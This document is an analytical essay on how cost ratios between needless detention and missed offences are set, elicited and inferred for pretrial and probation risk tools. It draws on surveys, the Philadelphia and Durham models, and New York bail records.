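How much people would pay to avoid a crime depends on their wealth as well as how much they mind the crime. Stevenson gives the example of Warren Buffett, who could pay far more to avoid a burglary than someone earning $40,000 a year, even if he minded it no more. In the household survey, respondents valued avoiding an armed robbery about 3.5 times as highly as avoiding a serious assault, which is hard to believe unless they were pricing something other than the victim's suffering. Stevenson and Mayson compared the harms of detention and crime without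 using dollar values.

Stevenson and Mayson say they take existing law as given without endorsing it. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed pretrial detention for dangerousness when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. They derive two principles from this and related doctrine. Detention must prevent more harm than it inflicts, and the detainee's suffering counts in full because the state may not punish people before trial.

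A lawyer could object that "outweighs" doesn't have to mean adding up harms. Judges often weigh interests by their importance in the abstract, and *Salerno* involved an alleged crime boss, not a group of forty people with a small average risk. But a court that rejects adding up harms still has to explain what it is weighing, and there is no other method in *Salerno*.

Stevenson described the survey on the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed the hardships of being in jail and of being a crime victim, so that both were fresh in their minds. They then chose between time in jail and being the victim of a crime, such as a month in jail or a burglary. Anyone who chose the month in jail was then asked about a longer stay, such as a year. Finally, an open question asked how long a jail stay would be as bad as a burglary. The survey covered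 burglary, robbery and serious assault.

The median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days and an assault with a month. *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention* (Carter, 2021) reproduces the spread of answers. A respondent at the 10th percentile gave a shorter time than about 90% of the others. The last column is calculated from the assault answers, on the assumption that two months in jail are twice as bad as one.

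| Respondent | Burglary | Robbery | Serious assault | What would justify one month in jail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day | 30 assaults prevented |
| 25th percentile | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days | 6 assaults prevented |
| Median | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month | 1 assault prevented |
| 75th percentile | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months | 17% chance of an assault |
| 90th percentile | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years | 2.4% chance of an assault |

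People disagree enormously, but Stevenson and Mayson report very similar medians across race, gender and class. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, they add that nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third that they or a loved one had been a crime victim. The medians in these groups almost matched the overall medians. They use this to answer the worry that respondents were guessing about places they had never seen. It helps, though a loved one's account of jail is still second-hand.

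Some features of the survey could have biased the answers. The first question asked about a month in jail, which may have made a month seem reasonable and would tend to lengthen the answers of people with no firm view. Asking people to list hardships may have made them think of the worst effects of jail or of burglary. The highest answers also look noisy, since the 90th percentile is longer for burglary than for robbery, while the median is longer for robbery.

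A similar survey gives the result some support. Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently asked people how much prison time they would endure to avoid various crimes, to learn when a sentence is out of proportion to the harm. They found that courts routinely impose sentences more than ten times as harmful as the crime. *Choosing Freedom*, an Inquest essay by all four researchers, notes one difference between the two surveys. Women in Bambauer and Roth's survey were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant gender difference.

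The same essay concedes that people may imagine both experiences inaccurately, and that it isn't obvious whose answers should count most. Researchers could get better-informed answers by asking only people who have been jailed or assaulted. Those answers would still vary, because two people can know exactly what jail is like but disagree about how bad it was.

### Forty months in jail for one arrest

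Defendants in COMPAS's highest-risk group have a 2.5% chance of being rearrested for a violent crime within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such rearrest. By the median answer, a month in jail is as bad as an assault, so detaining all forty does forty times as much harm as it prevents. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention to prevent crime is almost never justified on cost-benefit grounds.

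If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, the cut-off formula gives one divided by one, so the court needs to be certain that the defendant would commit an assault that month. Even certainty would not justify a month in jail to prevent a single lesser crime. By the median answers, the month has to prevent ten robberies or thirty burglaries. A shorter stay lowers the required risk, and the article in The Appeal suggests that two weeks of detention might be justified for someone with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time. This assumes that two weeks are half as bad as a month. If a person loses a job in the first few days, two weeks may be nearly as bad as a month, and the required risk would be much closer to 100%.

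Considering a longer period of detention hardly helps the court justify it, because a longer stay does more harm as well as preventing more crime. People with the PSA's violence flag have an 8% chance of violent rearrest over six months. Although that is much higher than 2.5%, it still works out at 75 months in jail for each violent rearrest prevented.

The 2.5% figure counts rearrests, although the article in The Appeal calls it a rate of violent offending. The conclusion would hold even if police arrested only one violent offender in four, because the true risk would then be 10%, still a tenth of what the median respondent requires. The figure may also overstate the risk of a crime as serious as the assault in the survey, since some violent arrests are for much less serious acts.

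Counting other crimes adds little to the case for detention. Suppose that a defendant had a 2.5% chance of committing a serious assault in the next month, a 10% chance of a robbery and a 50% chance of a burglary. The median answers treat a robbery as a tenth as harmful as a serious assault and a burglary as a thirtieth as harmful, so the expected harm is equivalent to $0.025 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.5/30 = 0.052$ assaults. Detaining the defendant for the month would still do about nineteen times as much harm as it prevented.

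Stevenson and Mayson leave out indirect harms and public spending. They argue that including these would not change the main result, because crime and incarceration both frighten communities and cost the state money. For the median respondent, they are probably right. To change the result, the wider harms of crime would have to make each assault forty times as bad, relative to detention, as the victim's suffering alone makes it. For a respondent at the 75th percentile, the factor is only about seven, which might seem plausible to someone who thinks one attack can keep everyone off a street.

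They also don't count deterrence. If the prospect of immediate jail deters other people from offending, each detention prevents more crime than the detainee would have committed. But *Salerno* upheld detention as regulation, not punishment, and a court that jailed an unconvicted person to deter others would struggle to keep that distinction.

The choice between median and mean matters more than any of this. If the five assault answers in the table were equally common, their average would be about ten months in jail per assault, which would put the cut-off near 10%. But the same answers can also be expressed as the number of assaults that are as bad as a month in jail. Their average is then 7.4, which makes a month in jail over seven times as bad as an assault, rather than about a tenth as bad. The median gives the same answer in both directions, which is a good reason to use it, but it makes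 the headline result depend on the middle respondent and ignores how strongly the people at either end feel.

About one respondent in ten gave an answer that would justify jailing the COMPAS group for a month, since the break-even point at the 90th percentile is 2.4%. A person can hold that view without being confused or prejudiced. It is unusual in this survey but probably much more common among people who set detention policy.

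The survey's most serious gap is that it covered nothing worse than a nonsexual assault, so it gives no value for rape or homicide. For a general violence score this may not matter much. If one in fifty of the COMPAS group's violent rearrests was for a killing (an invented share), preventing one killing would take 2,000 months in jail, or 167 years. A tool aimed at homicide could require less jail time. In Philadelphia's test data, 147 of the 2,340 people whom the murder model flagged were charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. Jailing all of them for those two years would have meant about 32 years in jail for each person charged. Many people would consider a killing worse than 32 years in jail. Those charges include attempts that the victim survived, the group was on probation or parole rather than awaiting trial, and few defendants wait two years. Still, the comparison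 is close enough that "almost never" can't be supported without a survey that asks about homicide.

### Counting the accused for less

Stevenson and Mayson suspect that the gap between their result and the number of people in jail exists because judges and lawmakers give less weight to the suffering of the accused than to that of potential victims. If a detainee's suffering has weight $w$ and the victim's has weight 1, the cut-off becomes $wD/V$. At the median answers, detaining the COMPAS group for a month makes sense only if $w$ is 1/40 or less, which means treating forty months in jail for a defendant as no worse than one month in jail for a potential victim.

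The jail population has other possible explanations. An official at the 90th percentile needs no discount, and one at the 75th needs a weight of about 0.15. Others may overestimate the risk or care about flight, which the survey does not cover. Many people are also in jail because they could not pay bail, without any judge deciding that they were dangerous enough to detain.

Respondents to the survey are told to imagine both harms happening to themselves, which is meant to exclude discounting. Stevenson said on the podcast that if the question had been about sending George to jail or letting Maria suffer a burglary, respondents would have assumed that George had done something bad. Researchers could test this prediction by giving the same choices to two groups, one in the first person and one about George and Maria. The difference between the groups' answers would be an estimate of the discount.

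Whether any discount is legitimate is a separate question. Stevenson and Mayson list several possible reasons for one, but some deserve no weight, such as the fact that the accused are disproportionately Black, brown and poor. The idea that people forfeit their right to liberty when they are arrested conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

Another possible reason is that convicted defendants get credit for time already served, so they would have spent that month locked up anyway. But Ferzan points out in *The Trouble with Time Served* that defendants who are acquitted or whose cases are dismissed get nothing for their time in jail, and that the credit lets the state avoid facing the full harm of detention. If credit gets a convicted defendant out of prison a month earlier, it also cancels part of the benefit of detention along with part of the harm, because the defendant is free to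 commit crimes in that later month instead.

Stevenson and Mayson find one reason for discounting a defendant's welfare hard to dismiss, the thought that an accused person bears some blame for the risk. They don't resolve the question, but they allow that it can seem unjust to give a defendant's welfare the same weight as that of someone he has credibly threatened. If a man has told his former wife that he will beat her, for example, many people would think that he should bear more of the burden of uncertainty than she should. By the median answers, a judge who counted his month in jail at a quarter of its value would detain him at a 25% risk of a serious assault. This argument depends on the threat, which a court can examine at a hearing. It doesn't justify discounting the welfare of someone whose only link to a future victim is a high risk score.

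## What happens when officials and the public are asked

Stevenson and Mayson's respondents compared two harms they imagined suffering themselves. Other researchers have asked how probable violence must be before the state may confine someone, or how many times worse one error is than the other. The formulas for cut-offs connect the three kinds of answer. For example, someone who would detain at a 25% risk should also say that releasing a person who turns violent is three times as bad as detaining a person who would not have (a cost ratio of 3:1). People with settled views would give consistent answers to all three questions. The answers so far suggest that most people have real views about these harms but no single number in mind.

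### Asking for a probability

Like pretrial detention, civil commitment, the forced hospitalisation of people with a mental disorder, can rest on what a person might do. Most American states allow courts to order it on that basis. In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003), Monahan and Silver noted that experts widely agreed that choosing a threshold was a matter of policy, but that nobody had asked policymakers to choose one. They showed 26 judges five risk classes from an earlier study and asked at which class they would order short-term commitment for danger to others. As a group, the judges chose the third class, whose members had a 26% likelihood of committing a violent act.

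A 26% cut-off implies a cost ratio of 2.8:1. But the judges could choose only among five classes, so 2.8 is the lowest ratio consistent with their choice. If people in the second class had, say, a 10% risk, committing the third class and releasing the second would fit any ratio from 2.8 to 9. The judges also varied greatly, so the group's choice may reflect the views of only some of them. A patient's freedom could depend on which judge heard the case even if every judge had the same accurate risk estimate.

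Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, had already found a reason to be careful with such figures. They recruited 191 people, mostly students, through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and gave each one 32 short descriptions of invented mental patients. The descriptions varied eight features, such as whether the patient had assaulted anyone or was often angry. For each patient, respondents estimated the probability of the patient harming someone within three years, said whether the patient was dangerous, and decided whether to force the patient into hospital if he or she refused to go.

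All respondents read the same descriptions, but they marked their probabilities on one of two scales. One ran from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The other offered several small probabilities, including 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and ended at "greater than 40%".

| | Scale in steps of 10% | Scale with small probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of harm | 44% | 12% |
| Patients judged dangerous | 37.0% | 30.5% |
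| Patients judged to need coercion | 48.6% | 40.4% |
| Median threshold for coercion | 60% | 20% |
| Implied cost ratio | 0.67:1 | 4:1 |

Judging by their thresholds, the first group thought a needless hospitalisation was worse than a missed act of violence, while the second thought a missed act was four times as bad. Two groups from the same campus are unlikely to have disagreed this much. On both scales, the median threshold was about 60% of the way along the printed line, so respondents seem to have picked a position on the line more than a probability. In the invented county, a 60% cut-off would detain nobody and a 20% cut-off would detain 300 people.

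The same problem may affect the judges' answer. The third of the five classes is the middle option, and judges without a firm view may have chosen it for that reason. Monahan and Silver's design avoids one source of error because the judges did not have to estimate anyone's risk. But different classes might have produced a different threshold.

Slovic and Monahan's respondents were much more consistent about which patients were riskier than about how likely each patient was to cause harm. Across the two scales, the average probabilities for the 32 patients correlated at 0.95, and the shares of respondents who favoured coercion correlated at 0.89. Decisions about coercion also changed far less than the stated probabilities. One patient's average probability of harm was 51% on the first scale and 13% on the second, but the share who would force that patient into hospital only fell from 48%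 to 39%. The researchers report that they found the same pattern in a second study with forensic clinicians, whose opinions courts use.

Some respondents had no clean cut-off. Slovic and Monahan tested whether each person's decisions fitted a rule of the form "coerce above this probability, and not below it". On the scale in steps of ten, and leaving out people who gave every patient the same answer, 58% would have fitted such a rule perfectly if three or fewer of their 32 decisions were changed. The rest were using the probability loosely or weighing other things. Respondents would have forced into hospital 30% of the patients they did not consider dangerous. They gave more weight to delusions when deciding on coercion than when judging danger, so many probably thought that hospital would help the patient. A cost ratio calculated from such a person's threshold would reflect both the value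 of treatment and the fear of violence. Jail offers much less treatment, so a threshold for commitment can't be applied directly to bail.

### Asking people to choose between two harms

Mossman and Hart (1993), in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, avoided probabilities by asking people which of two experiences they would prefer. In two pilot studies, most people chose three days of hospitalisation over being attacked by someone with a knife, but a substantial minority chose the attack.

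Anyone who would rather face the attacker considers three days of confinement the greater harm, so by their own judgment even certainty that a patient would attack would not justify it. Everyone else's cut-off is below 100%, but a single choice doesn't show how far below. To find out, a researcher has to lengthen the hospital stay until the respondent switches, as Stevenson and Mayson did with jail. If someone would accept up to thirty days to avoid the attack, and thirty days are ten times as bad as three, that person's cut-off for a three-day stay is 10%.

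Mossman and Hart concluded that their respondents implicitly favoured strict standards for commitment, under which hospitals would release a large fraction of potentially violent people. Respondents also varied widely in how much they tolerated each error. Both results resemble Stevenson and Mayson's, which is some evidence that they do not depend on one survey's wording, although both surveys asked people to imagine the harms happening to themselves. Some of the minority may also have pictured escaping the attack unhurt, and some may have particularly dreaded psychiatric hospitals. Describing each experience in more detail would narrow those differences, but the answers would then apply to fewer real cases.

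### Philadelphia's ten

Probation officials in Philadelphia directly gave a cost ratio of 10:1 for the murder model. The ratio came from a research project that later produced the forecasts the department used every day. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes how the ratio changed.

Before the project, most people on probation saw an officer once a month for 10 to 15 minutes, whatever their record. The department's leaders wanted to spend more time on people likely to be violent and much less on everyone else. The researchers therefore built random forests that sorted each new probation case into three groups. The model labelled a case "High Risk" if it predicted a serious offence (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime) within two years, "Moderate Risk" if it predicted only lesser offences, and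 "Low Risk" if it predicted none.

Before they could build a model, the researchers had to ask the leaders how much worse it was to miss a serious offender than to supervise someone else as High Risk. The leaders said it was ten times worse. Barnes and Hyatt place this exchange early in the project, so the leaders' answer may be the one they gave for the murder model. If it was a new answer, they gave the same ratio for missing any serious offender, including a robber, as they had for missing a murderer.

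The model the researchers built with this ratio put far more people in the High Risk group than the department could supervise. The records behind the department's third model show why. Of 119,935 cases, 11,580 led to a serious offence. At 10:1, putting nobody in the High Risk group would cause $10 \times 11{,}580 = 115{,}800$ units of harm, and putting everybody in it would cause 108,355. Officials who meant the ratio literally should therefore have preferred intensive supervision for everyone on probation in the city to intensive supervision for no one.

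The leaders then spent weeks studying caseloads and staffing, and decided they could handle at most about 15% of cases as High Risk, with 25 to 30% as Moderate and the rest as Low. The researchers built and discarded at least 30 models, adjusting the ratio, the predictors and the definitions. Three models went into daily use, the first in March 2009 and the third in November 2011. The third produced these results.

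| | Serious offence within two years | No serious offence | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast High Risk | 7,112 | 11,700 | 18,812 |
| Forecast Moderate or Low Risk | 4,468 | 96,655 | 101,123 |
| All | 11,580 | 108,355 | 119,935 |

Barnes and Hyatt divide 11,700 by 4,468, which gives a ratio of error counts, but they write that the final cost ratio "turned out to be approximately 2.6". They add that the department considered a false negative slightly more than two and a half times as costly as a false positive. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013), a magazine article about the project, reports that the department "decided on" this ratio.

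### Where the 2.6 came from

The number of false positives minus the number of false negatives always equals the number of people flagged minus the number who offend, which here is 7,232. The department had fixed the size of the High Risk group and the records had fixed the number of serious offenders, so the ratio of false positives to false negatives depended only on how many of those offenders the model found. It found 61%. With the same number of flags, the ratio would have been 3.5 if the model had found 75% and 2.0 if it had found 40%. The officials could have held the same opinion of crime and supervision in all three cases.

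The ratio also changes when the model is used on new cases. Barnes and Hyatt tested the third model on people who had started probation in 2001, whose records they had not used to build it. It put 14.9% of them in the High Risk group and identified only 35% of the serious offenders. If serious offending was as common among them as in the later records, out of every 1,000 cases the model correctly flagged 34 people, wrongly flagged 115 and missed 63. On that assumption, the unchanged model wrongly flagged about 1.8 people for every serious offender it missed.

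The trade-offs the model made are a better guide to its implied cost ratio. In the records behind the third model, it raised 1.6 false alarms for each correct flag and left alone 21.6 harmless people for each offender it missed. Its flags are therefore consistent with any cost ratio from 1.6 to 21.6, which includes both 2.6 and the leaders' original ten. On the 2001 cases, under the same assumption, the range is roughly 3.4 to 12.5, which includes ten but not 2.6. Officials who believed that a missed serious offender was ten times as bad as needless supervision had no reason to be unhappy with the final model, and they may never have changed their minds.

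These ranges treat everyone outside the High Risk group alike, although Moderate and Low Risk cases got different supervision. They still show that the fall from 10 to 2.6 is not evidence that the officials came to care less about victims or more about the people they supervised.

The staff limit partly determined which offences the department counted as serious and how far ahead it tried to predict them. Barnes and Hyatt explain that predicting serious offences over five years, instead of two, would have pushed the number of actual offenders above 15% of cases. With only 15% of cases flagged, the model would then have had to produce more misses than false alarms, which the department found unacceptable. Adding burglary and simple assault to the list of serious offences would have caused the same problem.

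The choice of two years also affects who counts as a false positive. Among the 2001 cases that the third model forecast as High Risk, 36% led to a serious offence within five years and 45% within eight. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that many of the errors were forecasts that came true after the two years had ended. This is a fair point about the model's ability to rank people, but a less persuasive defence of the supervision, because weekly visits in the first two years are unlikely to prevent a robbery in the seventh. Also, 14% of the Low Risk cases led to a serious offence within eight years, so almost any group forecast as High Risk would have included some late offences.

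### The case for letting leaders choose

Barnes and Hyatt defend the process by arguing that an agency's leaders must choose the balance of errors because they will live with the consequences. In the magazine article, Barnes repeats that this "is not the job of the team's statisticians". Barnes and Hyatt expected the first number to be rough and meant it to produce a first model whose errors the leaders could look at and react to.

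This is a reasonable way to find out what someone thinks. A person who says "ten" may not know how ten would affect a caseload, and a table showing 11,700 needless placements is much more concrete. The leaders also knew things that the statisticians did not, such as what close supervision involves and how many officers would be available. Otherwise, an analyst would probably have accepted the software's 1:1 default.

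Limits on officers' time explain the changes in the ratio without any judgement about harm. The department raised the share of cases in the High Risk group from 12% under the first model to 14.9% under the third, measured on the 2001 cases, and Barnes and Hyatt attribute this to its growing comfort with larger caseloads. That is a sensible way to run a department, and the department handled 28% more cases with 15% fewer staff. Leaders are also more exposed to one kind of error than the other. A murder by someone in the Low Risk group could end a leader's career, while the people whom the model wrongly flagged would mostly bear that error themselves. If those affected should choose the ratio, people on probation and people in the neighbourhoods where they live have as good a claim to be asked as the leaders do.

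The answer also depends on what a flag leads to. Berk and colleagues chose 1:2 for missed court dates because needless flags could be very costly in total, and they called that ratio "broadly consistent with stakeholder preferences". People in the same line of work can therefore rank the two errors in opposite orders, and a ratio chosen for one decision is a poor guide to another.

Researchers still check cost ratios by counting errors. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) sets a target cost ratio of 8:1 for forecasts of arrest for a violent crime and treats a result within about 10% of it as acceptable. For White offenders, it reports an "empirical cost ratio" of 7.4, from 11,246 false positives and 1,527 false negatives. When the model forecasts a violent arrest for someone in this group, it is wrong 85% of the time.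 The paper attributes this to the policy choice of 8:1, but the rarity of violence and the limits of the predictors also contribute. The model happens to be compatible with its target because it raises 5.7 false alarms for each correct flag, fewer than the eight that 8:1 allows. The murder model in Philadelphia also hit its target ratio of errors, but its forecasts were not compatible with that target.

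### Durham's ratios and the 98% claim

Police in Durham, England, used a similar method for a decision closer to bail. After an arrest, a custody officer decides whether to release the suspect, keep them in custody, prosecute, or deal with the case out of court. Durham Constabulary and Geoffrey Barnes, one of the Philadelphia researchers, built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to support that decision. The force has since withdrawn it. HART was a random forest of 509 trees, built on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. It used Philadelphia's three categories and a two-year period, with a slightly different list of serious offences.

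Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested HART on all 14,882 custody records from 2013. Urwin, who did this research within the force, writes that the force decided the cost ratios. However, Urwin calculated the ratios in the table comparing "cost ratios" afterwards, from the model's errors. They can't show how much weight the force gave to a missed offender, and they move in different directions.

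| Ratio of errors | 2008–2012 records | 2013 records |
|---|---|---|
| All High Risk false positives to all High Risk false negatives | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| High forecasts with no offence to Low forecasts with a serious offence | 2.2 | 3.1 |

These ratios changed because the model sorted the new suspects less accurately and because those suspects behaved differently. Urwin emphasises the second row and concludes that the model became more cautious when applied to a more dangerous group of suspects, but HART's trees were the same in both tests. If these were cost ratios, the first row would mean that the force had become less worried about missing serious offenders, and the second would mean that it had become more worried.

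The same practice makes three tools appear to reflect fairly precise judgements, but the trade-offs between flagged and unflagged people fit a much wider range of judgements.

| Tool and records | Ratio of false positives to false negatives | Cost ratios that fit the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia's third model, records used to build it | 2.6 | 1.6 to 21.6 |
| HART, records used to build it | 2.8 | 1.1 to 26 |
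| HART, 2013 records | 2.2 | 2.0 to 13.5 |
| Violent arrest forecasts, White offenders | 7.4 | 5.7 to 20.7 |

Urwin's best-known result is that the force could be "98% sure" of avoiding the worst kind of error. The full 2013 results show that this figure, like the others reported, is a percentage of all 14,882 records.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
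| High Risk | 6.26 | 10.01 | 2.23 |
| Moderate Risk | 4.88 | 32.53 | 13.55 |
| Low Risk | 0.73 | 5.81 | 24.02 |

Of the suspects whom HART forecast as Low Risk, 2.4% went on to commit a serious offence, compared with 12% of all suspects. The forecast was therefore right for about 98% of the suspects labelled Low Risk, whereas a force that called every suspect low risk would have been right for 88%. The label was informative, since suspects who received it were about a fifth as likely as the average suspect to commit a serious offence.

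The claim leaves out most of the serious offenders whom HART failed to flag, because only those forecast as Low Risk count as misses. In 2013 there were 108 of these, while another 726 suspects committed a serious offence after a Moderate Risk forecast. HART put 53% of the eventual serious offenders in the High Risk group, down from 73% in the earlier records, so a custody officer who read "98%" as the chance that HART would catch a dangerous suspect would be badly wrong. The Moderate group included half of all suspects, and 9.6% of them committed a serious offence, not far below the 11.9% for suspects in general.

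Whether Moderate misses matter less depends on what officers do with a Moderate forecast. If suspects forecast as Moderate get some supervision or help, missing a future rapist that way may be less harmful than calling him low risk, and Urwin's focus on the worst error in the table makes sense. If officers release Moderate and Low suspects on the same terms, the two errors don't differ in practice. The force needed a cost for each of the six kinds of error in the table, not just a single ratio for High Risk.

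### How officers forecast without the tool

Urwin also compared HART with custody officers. In 888 cases in the autumn of 2016, before learning HART's forecast, officers predicted whether police would arrest the suspect for a new offence in the Durham area within two years and whether any such offence would be serious. Their answers put 6% of suspects in the High Risk group, compared with HART's 15%. When HART forecast High Risk, the officers agreed 10% of the time. They placed 64% of suspects in the Moderate group, which Urwin suggests is the safest answer for someone who fears being wrong in either direction.

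Urwin suspects that officers had no cost ratio in mind. The form of the questions is another possible explanation. A person who is asked "Do you think this suspect will commit a serious offence?" will probably say yes only if it seems more likely than not. That is a 50% cut-off, which implies a 1:1 cost ratio. Few suspects have a risk that high, since only 12% commit a serious offence. HART labelled suspects High Risk at much lower probabilities because its builders had weighted it to avoid misses. The officers and the tool could therefore have agreed exactly on every suspect's risk and still disagreed about most of the High Risk labels.

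Researchers would have to ask officers what they would do with each suspect, or at what risk they would act, to find out whether they shared the force's priorities. Officers' forecasts cannot show this, because a forecast is not a decision. The comparison also cannot show whose forecasts were more accurate, as Urwin acknowledges, because the two-year period had hardly begun.

Philadelphia and Durham did at least ask people about costs. Russell reviewed validation reports for justice tools and found that they usually gave the area under the curve and simple correlations. The area under the curve is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not. It measures how well the tool ranks people and doesn't change with the cut-off, so a county can read such a report without learning how many people its own rule would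 needlessly detain.

Russell also argues that officials who have never chosen a ratio may drift towards needless intervention, because an institution accepts many small harms to separate individuals more easily than one large harm that the whole community feels. Russell offers no measurements to support this argument about incentives. If it is right, an agency without a stated ratio will tend to behave as though it had a high one. Russell recommends discussing the trade-off with leaders, front-line workers and the communities affected.

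### What the public will accept

Members of the public can also give a ratio, and they seem to want a lower one than the tools' builders use. In an experiment with 575 Americans, researchers randomly varied the stage of the criminal process and the severity of the offence, and asked each person to choose a cost ratio for a risk tool. People generally preferred ratios that allowed more false positives than false negatives, but they would tolerate fewer false positives than existing tools produce. Their answers varied with the severity of the offence, as they should if people were thinking about harm. They also varied with numeracy, which is more troubling because a person's numeracy has no bearing on how harmful jail is.

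The gap between the public and the tools is suggestive, but it should be read with the Philadelphia case in mind. If a tool's published ratio is a count of errors, it may differ from the public's answers even when the tool's builders and the public weigh the errors the same way. The wording of the question matters for the same reason. "How many people would you needlessly detain to prevent one offence?" asks for a cost ratio, while "How many false alarms should there be for each missed offender?" asks for a count of errors. A respondent could easily confuse the two.

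People also disagree about which error is worse. According to the law review article *Error Aversions and Due Process*, many people consider crime control at least as important as avoiding wrongful convictions. The article connects this view to divisions over bail and sentencing reform. It also argues that many jurors are not inclined to hold the state to its high burden of proof, so courts should stop relying on the reasonable doubt instruction alone to protect defendants. Judges are fond of Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That preference may be a poor guide to what the public would choose for detention, where legal protections are already weaker.

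Because of this disagreement, an average public ratio could be misleading in much the same way as the jail survey's average. A county that adopted a middle figure might satisfy few of its residents. It could still use such a survey to check whether its present cut-off is within the range of residents' views, which would be useful if the cut-off came from a software default.

### How steady the answers are

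In six experiments with 3,484 American adults, people were more willing to accept mistakes before they occurred than afterwards. They thought it was more important to prevent a guilty person from escaping punishment than to correct the mistake later, but for wrongful punishment they thought correction was more important than prevention.

If people think about detention in the same way, officials who set a cut-off in advance will tolerate more needless detentions than they could accept when faced with the people detained. In a criminal trial, evidence of innocence sometimes emerges and forces a second look. A needless pretrial detention leaves no such evidence, so an official's first, more tolerant answer is likely to stand for as long as the cut-off does.

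Asking the same person in more than one way would expose some of this instability. An official in the invented county who says "ten" has implied a cut-off of 9.1%, which would detain everyone with a risk of 10% or more. That would be 600 of the 1,000 people arrested, 490 of them needlessly. Most officials would probably balk at this, as the Philadelphia leaders did when they saw the size of their High Risk group. But the total is a poor test of the ratio, because it includes detentions the official would have approved at a much lower one. It is fairer to show the effect of the last step alone. Lowering the cut-off from 20% to 10% detains 300 more people, which prevents 30 offences and needlessly detains 270 people, or nine for each offence prevented. An official who stands by ten should accept that step, and one who refuses it has a ratio below nine.

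The interviewer would then need to ask why the official refused. In Philadelphia, it would have been useful to ask the leaders whether they would put more people in the High Risk group if they had twice as many officers. A yes would suggest that the limit came from the budget, and a no would suggest that they thought the extra supervision was not worth its burden on the people supervised. The interviewer should also vary the order of the options and the range of the scale, given how much the printed scale changed the Oregon students' answers.

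The official can give an approximate ratio, as long as it is precise enough to determine the cut-off. In the county, any ratio between 4 and 9 leads to a 20% cut-off, so an official who wavers between 5 and 8 has given a usable answer. Saying 3 on Monday and 6 on Thursday is too inconsistent to use, because the county would detain 120 people under the first ratio and 300 under the second.

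## Inferring cost judgements from judges' decisions

Researchers can avoid the problems of asking officials for a cost ratio by inferring one from which people judges release. This revealed cost ratio is based on real decisions, but it depends on a model of how the judges made them.

### Finding a judge's threshold

Economists usually assume that a judge estimates how likely each defendant is to miss court or commit a crime, and releases those whose risk is below a personal threshold. If the judge is minimising expected harm, the threshold is $1/(1+R)$, so a researcher who knows the threshold can calculate the cost ratio $R$. The threshold lies between the risk of the riskiest person released and that of the least risky person detained. If those risks were 24% and 26%, the judge's ratio would be between 2.8:1 and 3.2:1.

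The average risk of the people a judge releases can't be used as the judge's threshold. In the invented county, a judge who detains everyone with a risk of 20% or more releases 700 people, of whom 50 (about 7%) offend. Treating that 7% as the threshold would give a cost ratio of 13:1, but the judge's decisions fit only ratios from 4:1 to 9:1.

The risk at which judges switch from release to detention is hard to find in real records. Outcomes exist only for people whom judges released, so researchers can't observe whether those detained would have missed court. Judges also learn things in court that no database contains. A defendant whose record suggests a 40% chance of missing court may arrive with an employer who promises to drive him there, and the judge may reasonably put the chance at 15% and release him. A researcher who has only the record will infer that the judge considers a missed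 court date at most 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary detention, when the judge may consider it up to 5.7 times as bad.

Even a researcher who knew everything the judge knew could not always tell whether an odd decision came from a bad forecast or unusual values. Suppose two judges each release a defendant whose true risk of missing court is 40%. The first thinks a missed court date is three times as bad as a needless detention, and so detains people whose risk is above 25%, but wrongly put this defendant's risk at 20%. The second estimated the risk correctly but thinks the two errors are equally bad, and so detains only people above 50%. The court file would be the same in both cases.

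### Reordering New York's defendants

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, looked for improvements that would not depend on a judge's values. They used records of arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision about release. They trained an algorithm on the defendants judges had released to predict who would miss court.

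To get around the missing outcomes, they compared lenient judges with strict ones, as Stevenson did in Philadelphia. Within a given courtroom and type of shift, which judge a defendant gets is largely a matter of chance. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. The researchers know whether each of the 90 missed court. They can have the algorithm pick the 20 riskiest of them to detain, then compare the number of missed court dates among the remaining 70 with the number among the 70 released by strict judges.

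The researchers estimate that the city could have used the algorithm's ranking to cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or to jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates. Someone who dislikes both missed court dates and unnecessary detention should prefer either option to the judges' decisions, however they weigh one against the other.

The choice between the two options depends on the ratio. In a slightly smaller sample from the same records, judges detained 28% of defendants, and 15.1% of those they released missed court. Applying the percentages to those figures gives a rough comparison.

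| Per 1,000 defendants | Detained | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | 280 | 109 |
| Algorithm, same number detained | 280 | 82 |
| Algorithm, same number of missed dates | 163 | 109 |

The second row has 117 more detentions than the third and 27 fewer missed dates, so it is better only if a missed court date is at least 4.4 times as bad as a detention. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) points out that the ranking doesn't determine what share of them judges should jail.

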